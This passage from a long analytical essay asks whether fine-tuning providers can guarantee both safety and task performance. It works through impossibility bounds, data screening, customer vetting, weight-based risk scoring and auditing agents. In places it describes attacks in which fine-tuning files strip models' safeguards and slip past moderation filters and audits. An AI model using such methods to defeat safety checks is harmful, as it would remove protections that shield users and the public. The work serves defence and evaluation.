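The argument says nothing about how the provider trains, so a better method would not help. For upload A, the model that the promise describes doesn't exist:

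There is an upload D such that, for every model M, M is unsafe or M does the task in D badly.

A provider might try to promise both by choosing a narrow safety test. If "safe" means passing a test with 500 fixed prompts, a model could memorise and refuse those prompts, do the customer's task, and comply with every other harmful request. It would be safe only on the test, much as the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained looked safe only on the standard questions. The safety limit therefore has to cover harmful requests in general, including the ones in the customer's file.

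Promising that the model will be "no worse than the base model" doesn't help much either. That replaces the 5% with the share of these requests that the base model already complies with. The conflict disappears only if that share is 90% or more, and a base model that complies that often has little safety to preserve.

### The conflict on a single request

The conflict can be measured on a single request from upload A, where every possible answer either complies or refuses. Suppose the safe target, the behaviour the provider wants, is to refuse with probability 0.99, while the task target, the behaviour in the customer's data, is to comply with probability 0.99.

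The total-variation distance between two probability distributions p and q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers E:

TV(p, q) = max over E of |p(E) − q(E)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Now take any model p, and let c be its probability of complying. The compliant answers are one possible set E, so the largest gap must be at least as big as the gap on that set:

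TV(p, task target) ≥ 0.99 − c

TV(p, safe target) ≥ c − 0.01

Adding the two lines removes c:

TV(p, task target) + TV(p, safe target) ≥ 0.98

So every model is at least 0.49 from one of the two targets. A model within 0.05 of the safe target is at least 0.93 from the task target.

More generally, if the task target complies with probability t and the safe target with probability s, the distances to the two targets sum to at least t − s. For a maths problem, the provider and the customer want the same answer, so the two targets can be identical and the bound creates no conflict. On upload A, however, the targets are nearly as far apart as possible.

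### What a compromise looks like

Many training methods aim for something between the two targets. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes three of them, SafeTune, Lisa and DeepAlign, which mix safety examples into the customer's data and use an adjustable setting to balance the two. In the simplest version, training minimises

task loss + λ × safety loss

where λ says how much weight the safety examples get. Suppose that the request is equally common in both datasets. Then the best possible model for this combined loss is

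p = (task target + λ × safe target) / (1 + λ)

The weighted sum of the two losses equals the loss on answers drawn from the mixture of the two targets, up to a constant factor. A model minimises that loss by matching the mixture exactly, so with the probabilities above it complies with probability (0.99 + 0.01λ) / (1 + λ).

| λ | Probability of complying | Distance from task target | Distance from safe target |
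|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 10.8% | 0.882 | 0.098 |
| 99 | about 2% | 0.970 | 0.010 |

In every row the distances sum to 0.98, the smallest total that any model can reach, so reducing one distance must increase the other. At λ = 1, the model complies with half of the harmful requests, which is far too many for the provider and too few for the customer. To bring compliance down to 5%, the provider has to set λ to 23.5, and the customer then gets the uploaded behaviour one time in 20.

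The provider can't choose the right λ in advance, either, because the effective weight depends on the customer's file. That weight is λ times the request's share of the safety data, divided by its share of the customer's file. If the request's share of the customer's file is ten times its share of the safety data, a λ of 9 has the effect of 0.9, and the model complies 53% of the time instead of 10.8%. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) points out that providers don't know beforehand whether an upload contains harmful prompts.

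That paper also measured how often the two aims conflict during training. It compared the gradients from customer data and safety data, meaning the directions in which each would change the weights, over 300 steps of training a model on both together. The model had no earlier safety training. More than 35% of the gradients conflicted, and harmful prompts in the customer data made this worse. This kind of conflict is weaker than the one on upload A, because a model that serves both aims may still exist even though a training step towards one would set back the other.

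### Chen and colleagues' bound on task loss

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same weighted loss for whole datasets. Its Theorem 2 puts an upper limit on how much task performance the customer can lose because of the safety examples.

They measure the cost as G, the model's average loss on the customer's task minus the lowest average loss that any model could have. Let w(x) be the share of the safety data that prompt x makes up. Then

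G ≤ λ × Σ w(x) × KL(safe target for x ‖ task target for x)

where the sum includes only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the customer's data. Chen and colleagues call this shared part the context overlap. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)], summed over the answers y

It is zero if p and q agree, and it grows large if q gives very little probability to answers that are common under p.

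The proof compares the trained model with a hypothetical hybrid model, which answers the customer's prompts as the customer's data does and all other prompts as the safety data does. The hybrid's task loss is therefore as low as possible. It errs only on prompts that appear in both datasets with different answers, because it gives the customer's answer there. The sum in the theorem measures how much these errors raise its safety loss.

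Training minimises task loss plus λ times safety loss, so this total can't be higher for the trained model than for the hybrid. If the trained model's task loss is higher, its safety loss must be lower. The safety loss can be lower by at most the sum, and multiplying the sum by λ gives the bound on G.

Uploads A and C show how the overlap affects the bound. If the provider's safety data contains none of the social-media posts in upload C, the overlap is empty and the bound is zero, so the safety examples don't reduce the customer's task performance. If the safety data contains some of the same posts with refusals as answers, the bound rises above zero, and the moderation tool may lose some accuracy by refusing to label them. With upload A, the safety data and the customer's file could consist of the same requests with opposite answers. For the probabilities used above, the divergence would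 be 0.98 × log 99, or about 4.5, and the bound would be about 4.5λ.

#### An upper bound is not an impossibility proof

Theorem 2 puts an upper bound on how much safety can reduce performance. The actual loss could be far smaller, or zero, so the theorem doesn't prove that safety must reduce performance, despite the word "fundamental" in the paper's title.

The bound can be loose. For the single request, it is 4.5, 40.5 and 446 when λ is 1, 9 and 99, while the compromise model's actual extra task loss is 0.64, 2.15 and 3.83. That loss never exceeds 4.5, however large λ is, because once the model copies the safe target, it can't move any further from the customer's data.

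To prove that a cost is unavoidable takes a lower bound, which the distance argument provides. It can be restated in terms of loss. If a model may comply with the request at most 5% of the time, its extra task loss is at least

0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.05) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.95) ≈ 2.9

whatever the training method. Theorem 2 is more useful in the other direction, as reassurance for customers whose prompts don't occur in the safety data.

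That reassurance depends on the strong assumptions that training finds the best possible model for the weighted loss and that a single setting of the model's weights can produce the hybrid's answers on every prompt. Real training stops short of the optimum, and because all prompts share the same weights, learning one kind of answer can change others.

#### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues' experiments do not closely match the problem a provider faces. They first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca and treated this as the safety training, although Orca is a dataset of summarising, reasoning and other ordinary instructions with answers written by GPT-4, not a collection of refusals. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets with LoRA, using Orca as the safety data, and varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9.

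A larger λ kept the model closer to Orca and raised its loss on the new task, as the theory predicts. The extra task loss was smallest for a dataset of code changes, which has little in common with Orca, and larger for Alpaca, whose instructions resemble Orca's. The researchers take this as evidence that context overlap matters. The result is suggestive, but overlap in the theorem means identical prompts, and two datasets on similar topics may share very few. The experiments also measured loss on training data and did not count harmful answers.

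The paper also claims that more overlap leads to less safety. Theorem 2 cannot support this because it bounds only the loss on the customer's task. Theorem 1 does bound the safety loss, but the overlap does not appear in that bound.

### Counting only the harmless part as the task

A provider could object that this argument relies on too literal a reading of "the uploaded task." On this view, the task in upload B is mathematics, and a model that solves the problems and refuses the few harmful requests does what any reasonable customer wants.

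Many researchers measure task performance this way. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) introduces a training method called GuardSpace and tests it on files with up to 20% harmful data. The harmful score stayed near the lowest possible level, and the model kept its accuracy on the task. This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because the accuracy figure covers only the harmless task. Learning nothing from the harmful examples would not lower a model's score.

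On upload B, a provider can sometimes keep both promises even under the literal reading. If 5% of the held-out examples are harmful, a model that solves every maths problem and refuses every harmful request scores 95%, which meets a 90% target but not a 98% one. If half the examples were harmful, the same model would score 50%.

So the objection succeeds for upload B, but only if the provider narrows its promise to performing well on the harmless part of the upload. Someone then has to decide which part that is. The customer could specify it in advance, or the provider could sort the examples, with some mistakes. Upload A has no harmless part, so the narrower promise covers none of its examples, and the provider could return the base model and claim to have kept its promise.

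### Denying that a harmful task has any value

Another objection is that a provider has no obligation to give customers good performance at writing malware. If harmful tasks have no legitimate utility, a model that refuses them hasn't lost any performance that should count, so upload A is not a counterexample.

This is a convincing reason to turn such customers away, but it doesn't defend the universal promise, because it narrows that promise to legitimate tasks. A customer also needs to know how the provider decides which tasks are legitimate, and the provider often can't tell from the file. Upload C, for example, is full of hateful posts, but its purpose is to get them taken down.

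Upload D, the software-vulnerability data, is harder still, because both defenders and attackers can use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that firms must take account of the benefits to defenders, because many cyber abilities are inherently dual-use, meaning they serve both harmless and harmful ends. A provider that gave the task in upload D a value of zero would lose those benefits.

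The problem predates hosted fine-tuning of chat models. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* warned that a model that is better at doing what users intend is also easier to misuse.

### Letting vetted customers have what others may not

A provider could train the model on upload D for a security firm it has vetted and refuse the same file from a stranger. This removes the premise that the model responds to a request the same way regardless of who sends it.

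A provider that looks only at the data can't guarantee both safety and task performance for every dataset. If a security firm and a burglar upload identical files, the provider must return the same kind of model to both. A model that explains how to exploit flaws is unsafe to give the burglar, but one that doesn't will perform worse on the firm's task. The right decision depends on facts about the customer that the file doesn't contain.

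#### Advice that an attacker can also read

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove a similar result with game theory. A defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither may have the computing power to find their best strategy alone. An AI system without that limit gives advice, and it doesn't know who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues show that the following can't all be true:

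- In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
- The defender and the attacker receive the same advice and can both interpret it.

The proof relies on the fact that, in almost all such games, someone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving linear equations. Finding the attacker's strategy from scratch is harder, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true. An attacker who can solve linear equations and do anything the defender can do therefore needs only the advice meant for the defender to find his own best strategy.

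Any two of the three conditions can hold together. The AI can advise only the defender, everyone, or no one. The last option corresponds to the provider that returns the base model unchanged.

In their numerical example, a treasure lies in one of two places, and each player chooses one to search. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and otherwise they get ½ each. The defender averages ½ without advice, ¾ if only she learns where the treasure is, and ½ again if both players learn it.

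The theorem doesn't rule out partial help. In another of their games there are four equally likely situations, and in two of them knowing the situation benefits only the defender. If the AI reveals only those two, the defender's average rises from ½ to ¾, while revealing all four would leave it at ½. Upload D may contain both information that benefits only the defender and information that doesn't. Repairs probably favour the defender more than attack instructions do, so a provider might be able to train on part of the file for anyone. However, the game is about advice rather than training data, and it assumes that each side aims only to beat the other.

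#### Checking who the customer is

Proposals to assess the user as well as the request go back several years. *Structured access* (2022) proposed controls on who may use an AI system and for what purpose. To prevent medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could vet its users instead of removing medical text from the training data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still called proposals to require authorisation for dual-use abilities "currently hypothetical".

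Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the content of a request isn't enough to show whether it is harmful. For example, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A model can use clues from the conversation to tell them apart, but an adversary can make those up. Wybitul therefore proposes evidence that is hard to fake, such as identity checks, institutional affiliations and government certificates. Training files have the same problem. If upload D contains a note that the flawed code is for teaching, the customer could have made that up too.

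By 2026, providers were running such schemes. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less often in legitimate security work. OpenAI first offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. By a simple refusal test, the model is probably less safe than GPT-5.4, as OpenAI intended. OpenAI argues that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

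In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer automatic blocks than other customers face. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists what the company considers when it reviews an organisation, including the nature of its work, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, the legal environment it operates in, and whom the work is ultimately for. A provider can't reliably determine any of this from a training file.

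A customer's level of access can determine whether a model completes a task. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each. Under the safeguards for ordinary customers, all 50 attempts stopped at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under the safeguards for Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis, and 34 succeeded under those for Red Team Access, which adds authorised simulated attacks. A test of the model alone would not have predicted these differences. This example involves an existing model, but a provider could run the same check on a customer before a fine-tuning job.

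Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker will pose as a defender to pass vetting if the advice is worth the trouble. Vetting also does little for upload A, since some requests are too dangerous to allow for almost any customer. Even Red Team Access, for example, blocks ransomware deployment.

By vetting customers, the provider can serve the security firm well and keep the model from the burglar. But its promise is then conditional, because it covers a file only when an approved customer submits it.

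### Exactly what is impossible

A provider cannot promise both safety and task performance for every dataset, with any current or future training method, if it must return a model for every upload, treats all users alike, and measures performance on the uploaded task, including any harmful examples. This assumes that the safety limit allows less harm than good performance on a harmful dataset would require, as any reasonable limit does.

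The proof no longer applies if the provider relaxes any one of these terms. For example, the provider could decline some uploads and return no model, or promise performance only on the harmless part of a file. It could also promise safety for every upload, but task performance only when the task is compatible with safety. Most customers may understand a provider's promise this way.

For many harmless uploads, a model that satisfies both sides clearly exists. With upload C, a provider could in principle build one by hand, using a switch that sends social-media posts to the customised model and everything else to the base model. The customer would get its labels, and the base model would refuse requests for bomb-making instructions as usual.

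Even when such a model exists, fine-tuning may not find it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) took harmless examples from ordinary instruction datasets and trained models on the 100 whose gradients conflicted least with safety. These models lost less safety than models trained on 100 random examples, but they still gave harmful answers to more than 52% of harmful test requests, whichever kind of safety training they had started with. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that the loss of safety depends on the task in ways that the task's similarity to the safety data does not explain, so similarity is not a reliable warning sign either. A provider that wants to make a conditional promise about harmless uploads therefore has to do more than establish that a file is harmless.

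## What screening the uploaded data can guarantee

The simplest conditional promise is "your model will be safe and useful, provided your data passes our check." It avoids the impossibility argument because the provider no longer has to return a model for every upload. Upload A, the entirely harmful file, would fail almost any check, so the provider would never train on it. But the promise holds only if every file that passes produces a safe and useful model, and it is of little use to customers if the check rejects files for legitimate work.

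### What Microsoft and OpenAI check

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud platform. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check that screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training. If the check finds content above a set severity level, the job fails. Microsoft then charges nothing, tells the customer which categories were found, and asks them to fix the data. The guide doesn't give the severity level, and customers can't change it. Any filter settings they have arranged for their finished models don't affect it.

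OpenAI has disclosed less. In 2023 it said it screened training data with its Moderation API, a public tool that scores text for several kinds of harm, and with a second system built on GPT-4. That year, Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 10 examples. DailyAI's *Simply fine-tuning LLMs can remove alignment guardrails* (2023) covered their work, quoted OpenAI's statement, and remarked that the screening didn't seem to be working. OpenAI's current guide to fine-tuning on text describes safety tests after training but no check of the uploaded data.

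An OpenAI customer whose fine-tuning file was rejected copied the rejection message into *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. According to the message, the file may contain too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it may be an attempt to create model outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some violating examples, but the message doesn't give a limit.

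For images, OpenAI instead excludes pictures that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and trains on the rest, according to its *Vision fine-tuning*. If it excludes too many pictures, the whole job fails, as an error message in *Vision Finetuning failure* shows. Azure has a similar rule with a limit of 200 skipped examples, according to a message that Hassan K (2025) posted on Microsoft's forum.

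OpenAI will soon have no new fine-tuning files to screen. According to its *Deprecations*, even active customers will no longer be able to create fine-tuning jobs starting January 6, 2027.

### Customers' reports of false alarms

Neither company states in its guide how often its check rejects harmless files. Customers have posted many complaints, but these are anecdotal. People whose files passed had little reason to post, and readers can't inspect the files of those who complained.

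In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic reports that OpenAI blocked a file meant to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. The file contained some crude language. OpenAI had accepted the same task on GPT-3.5. Its support team suggested using the Moderation API to find problem examples and then removing them. The academic then tried a public dataset of political tweets and got the same error. Another customer used the Moderation API to find 17 harmful examples among 900 and removed them, but OpenAI still refused the file.

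The rules also seem to vary between models and over time. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* says OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but refused it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Another, in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, says OpenAI blocked data it had accepted before. A file cleaned with one company's tool may still fail another company's checks, as Cohen (2024) found on Azure (*OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*). If these accounts are accurate, a customer can only find out whether a file meets the condition by submitting it.

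Some complaints about false alarms are mistaken. In the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, the customer wguo6358 reported a false-alarm rate of almost 80% for pictures of industrial settings, then realised that some of them contained faces, which the policy doesn't allow. Another customer counted roughly 100 false alarms in 22,000 images, or about 0.5%. An OpenAI employee acknowledged that the system sometimes blocks images incorrectly, and said the company had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse.

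Technical faults can also look like false alarms. *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning* reports that OpenAI skipped 1,730 of 9,443 examples, which the customer describes as mostly plant photos. The reasons included children and faces, but also broken links and invalid formats. In Hassan K's error message, 889 of the 1,062 problems were files that Azure did not recognise as images.

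### What an imperfect filter lets through

Suppose a file has 10,000 examples, of which 200 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful examples | 190 | 10 |
| 9,800 harmless examples | 98 | 9,702 |

Ten harmful examples get through, the same number Qi and colleagues used. Their 10 made up the whole file, while these are 0.1% of what remains, so the damage would probably be smaller. But nobody can guarantee from the count alone that it would be negligible.

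More generally, let N be the number of examples, h the harmful share, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

harmful examples missed = N × h × (1 − c)

harmless examples flagged = N × (1 − h) × f

share of flags that are correct = hc / [hc + (1 − h)f]

In the example, 66% of the flags are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 examples were harmful, the same filter would still flag about 100 harmless ones. Only 9% of its flags would then be correct, so a person reviewing them would mostly see harmless examples.

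The service would need a much better filter to guarantee that nothing harmful gets through. If misses are independent, a filter that catches 95% of harmful examples has a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance of catching all 200, or about 1 in 28,500. Even a 50% chance would require a catch rate of about 99.65%.

Real filters can also do far worse than this on particular files. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) report that OpenAI's moderation model flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. One flagged example was a musing about death. They also collected eight training files that other researchers had designed to undermine a model's safety, and the moderation model flagged nothing in most of them.

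### Removing examples or rejecting the file

A provider can remove the flagged examples and train on the rest, or it can reject the whole file. In the example above, removal discards 98 harmless examples and leaves 10 harmful ones in the training data.

A provider that rejects files must decide how many flags to tolerate. If it rejected every file with a flag, it would turn away practically all large uploads, because 10,000 harmless examples produce about 100 false alarms. With a limit of 200 flags, a harmless file of that size would pass, and the file with 200 harmful examples would be rejected because it produces about 288 flags. But a file with 50 harmful examples would produce only about 147 flags, so it would pass and all 50 would go into training. Removing the flagged examples would leave only two or three of the harmful ones. It therefore makes sense to remove flagged examples and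 also reject files with too many of them, as both companies do with images.

#### Upload B

Removal suits upload B, which mixes 950 maths problems with 50 harmful pairs. The same filter would leave two or three harmful pairs and delete nine or ten maths problems, a loss the customer would hardly notice.

If the provider rejects the file instead, a customer who collected it carelessly from the web at least learns that something is wrong, and one who planted the harmful pairs gets no model. But vague rejection messages, which make the check harder to abuse, also make it harder for an honest customer to know what to fix. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer says they had to cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it.

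#### Upload C

Removal could ruin upload C, the content-moderation data, because the filter would flag the posts that the model most needs to learn from. If 4,000 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and the filter removes 95% of those and 1% of the others, 200 hateful posts and 5,940 acceptable ones remain. A model that labels everything "acceptable" would correctly label 97% of the remaining posts but only 60% of the original ones. If the customer took its test examples from the cleaned file, it might not notice that the model fails to detect hateful posts.

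Rejecting the file is no better for the customer. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a job that failed because Azure flagged 70 examples as violent, although Ayala says the classifier being trained needs them. The organisation already had approval to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the check before training still stopped the job.

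A better check would assess what each answer teaches the model to do with the question. In upload C, the answers only teach it to label the questions. Ordinary content filters aren't designed to judge this. OpenAI's *Moderation* warns that even a refusal or other safety-aware response can trigger a flag.

The provider could also make exceptions for customers it has vetted. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, an OpenAI employee mentions a "trust tier" for which the company reviews customers' use cases, and wishes it were possible to tell harmful datasets from harmless ones more precisely.

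#### Upload D

The outcome for upload D, the software-vulnerability data, depends on the filter's categories. Microsoft's four categories don't include cybersecurity, so the file might pass unchanged. A filter that did cover cybersecurity could remove the explanations of attacks and keep the repairs. The model could then still learn to fix code, but it would be worse at explaining how an attacker might get in, and the security firm may need those explanations.

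Rejecting the file would deny the firm the repairs as well. A better filter can't settle whether to reject it, because that depends on who the customer is.

### Why harmless-looking data can still weaken safety

Content filters classify text, but a training example affects safety through the changes it makes to the model's weights. Those changes add up over thousands of examples, so they can make the model less safe even if no example contains anything objectionable.

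In May 2026, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* measured this accumulation. The researchers trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. They subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's to get a "danger direction" and a "safety direction." As a check, they moved the original model's weights along each direction without further training. The model became less safe along the danger direction and safer along the safety direction.

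They then trained Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples each from the ordinary instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, while the models became less safe.

The decline was sometimes sudden. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly, its safety rating from a separate scoring model fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the movement, then dropped below 1 during a much smaller further movement. The researchers suggest that a model can change somewhat and remain safe, but fails quickly once it leaves a safe region. Training on more data also did more damage. The rating ended at 3.8 with 3,000 Alpaca examples and at −0.3 with 50,000. A check that approves each example separately doesn't account for how the damage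 grows with the number of examples.

### Scoring each example by its effect on the weights

The same paper introduces a way to score individual examples, called Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation (SQSD). For an example z, the software calculates how one training step on z would change each weight matrix that LoRA adapts. The risk score is

risk(z) = Σₘ (⟨uₘ, dₘ⟩ − ⟨uₘ, sₘ⟩)

where uₘ is the change to matrix m, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, all scaled to length 1. The inner product ⟨u, d⟩ is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An example gets a high score if training on it moves the weights more towards the harmful copy than towards the safe one. The scaling matters because short answers otherwise get high scores whether or not they do more damage.

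The score can also be understood in terms of probability. Let θ be the original weights, θ_h the harmful copy's, L(z, θ) the loss on z and η the size of the training step. Before scaling, a standard approximation gives

(change from one step on z) · (θ_h − θ) ≈ η × [L(z, θ) − L(z, θ_h)]

The right-hand side is positive when the harmful copy assigns the uploaded answer a higher probability than the original model does, which can happen even when the answer itself is harmless.

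To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in each dataset by risk and took five groups of 1,000, from highest risk to lowest. They trained a separate model on each group. The table gives each model's harmful score, in percent, when the danger direction came from BeaverTails, a collection that includes harmful answers.

| Model and dataset | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
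|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

These are large differences between groups from the same ordinary datasets. The researchers repeated the test with a danger direction from another harmful dataset. In 10 of the 12 cases overall, the harmful score fell at every step from the highest-risk group to the lowest. The average gap between those two groups was 49.9 percentage points.

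A simpler method, which used an existing model to rate the safety of each example's text, produced an average gap of 43.8 points, so a good text classifier could presumably also flag some of the most damaging examples. But this method was much less reliable in the middle of the ranking, and the harmful score fell consistently in only one of six cases.

The scores partly carry over to other models. Scores from Qwen3-8B correctly ranked the groups for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, so a provider could screen data with a small model before training a large one. They also ranked the groups correctly for Llama-3.1-8B, but training on even the lowest-risk group left that model with a harmful score of 28.0%.

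A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that an example is safe to train on. The score ranks an example against others but doesn't set a level below which training is safe, and a result for 1,000 low-risk examples may not hold for 50,000. The scores also depend on which version of the model the calculation starts from. The researchers used versions whose safety was especially sensitive to small changes. When they started from a less sensitive version, the harmful score of the highest-risk Qwen group on Dolly fell from 71.3% to 38.4%, which means the method missed many of the worst examples.

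The main experiments measured safety but not how well the models did a customer's task, so they don't show what a customer would lose if the provider deleted the high-risk examples. For upload C, those examples might again be the most useful part of the file.

### Auditing the data and the model together

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute showed in 2025 that checking training examples one at a time cannot rule out misuse. In October 2025, Egler and colleagues proposed examining the whole fine-tuning job instead, after training but before the customer can use the model.

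They gave the work to an auditing agent, a language model that can use software tools and decide what to investigate next. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read examples from the file, request a summary of the whole file, run Python code, and put the same questions to the base model and the customised model. It could also test either model on 330 harmful requests, or adapt those requests to what it had learned from the training data. Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10 and the evidence for it.

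The researchers tested the agent on 13 customised models, all trained from GPT models through OpenAI's service. Eight were trained on the files designed to undermine safety, and five on files that the study counted as harmless. OpenAI had accepted the harmful files for training, so the eight models are direct counterexamples to the claim that a model is safe if its training data passes the provider's check. Some of these eight looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful requests.

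The agent audited each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows how often it caught the harmful models at two false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could do | Caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Read examples | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Read examples and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus run the tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
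| Use all the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The agent's best result, 56.2%, is much better than the moderation model's, and the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once. But it still missed 44% of the time, and Egler and colleagues say attackers could often evade it.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It is based on a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five files, and the researchers used those same audits to set the threshold. A threshold that avoided the false alarm would have lowered the detection rate to 6.2%.

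Results were more consistent when another agent reviewed 10 separate audits and then did its own investigation. With access only to the examples and the two models, this setup caught 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms.

The filter arithmetic also applies to whole jobs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are malicious. At the best detection rate, the agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A provider could use the alarms to choose which jobs to examine more closely, but if it cancelled every flagged job, most of the cancelled jobs would belong to innocent customers.

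However, some of the supposed false alarms were reasonable. One harmless file contained text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and the resulting model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Another file, much like upload D, contained insecure code labelled as educational, which could help someone obtain working attacks. Flagging these files is a mistake if the provider wants to identify malicious customers, but the agent may have found a real problem with the model's safety.

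An audit took several minutes. It cost about $1 when the agent only read examples and questioned the models, compared with an average of $120 for a fine-tuning job. With those limits, the agent caught 20.3% of the harmful cases at the 1% false-alarm rate. Using more tools cost more, and the arrangement with 10 audits would cost at least 10 times as much as a single audit.

### The promise that screening supports

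A provider can promise to carry out its intake check, and it can add a statistical promise about the filter if it has tested the filter on labelled examples. Neither extends to the behaviour of the customised model. With the error rates used above, the promise would be:

"Before training, we will check every example for the kinds of harmful content on our published list. We are 95% confident that, on examples like those in our published test, our filter catches at least 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags at most 1% of the harmless ones. We will remove the examples it flags, reject the file if they exceed our published limit, and tell you how many we flagged in each category. Passing this check does not guarantee that your model will be safe or do your task well."

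## What the training method can guarantee

Screening misses some files that make a model less safe, but the provider also decides how to train on the files it accepts. Many researchers have tried to build protection into the training itself. If that worked for any data, a provider could guarantee that its training keeps the model safe.

This promise doesn't cover task performance, so a provider could keep it by returning the base model unchanged. Its value to customers depends on how well the model can still learn harmless tasks.

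### Before, during or after the customer's training

Some methods prepare the base model before any customer uses it. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to stay safe despite such disturbances. Booster trains the model so that a step towards harmful answers makes less progress. The provider does this preparation only once for all customers, but can't adapt it to each job. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) warn in *Antibody* that the protection may fail when fine-tuning is long or the learning rate is high.

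Other methods act during the customer's training. Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety data, and keeps the weights close to where they started. SafeGrad compares the customer's gradient with a safety gradient and resolves conflicts between them. This protection may increase the provider's computing costs on every job. In timing tests by Entesari and Fazlyab, SafeGrad made each training step take 2.4 times as long, while Lisa added almost no time.

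A third group of methods, including SafeLoRA, described earlier, and Antidote, which looks for harmful weights and removes them, repairs the model after fine-tuning. These methods don't change the training, but the repair can also remove the task performance gained from it, as SafeLoRA's did in some maths tests.

Most of this work relies on experiments, but Chen and colleagues prove bounds for two approaches that act during training: penalising safety loss and limiting how far the weights may move.

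### Theorem 1: a penalty on safety loss

In the first approach, the provider adds safety examples and minimises task loss + λ × safety loss. Theorem 2, discussed earlier, limits how much task performance can drop as a result, and Theorem 1 limits how much safety the model can lose.

Let S be the model's average loss on the original safety data, minus the lowest average loss that any model could have. The provider may not have the original data, for instance because another company trained the base model, so it may have to use a substitute. The theorem gives only the general form of the bound, but the steps of the proof add up to

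S ≤ 2C/λ + 4C × TV(prompts) + 4C × TV(answers) + KL(answers)

The last three terms measure how much the substitute's prompts differ from the original's and how much its answers to them differ on average. C is a limit on the size of any log-probability.

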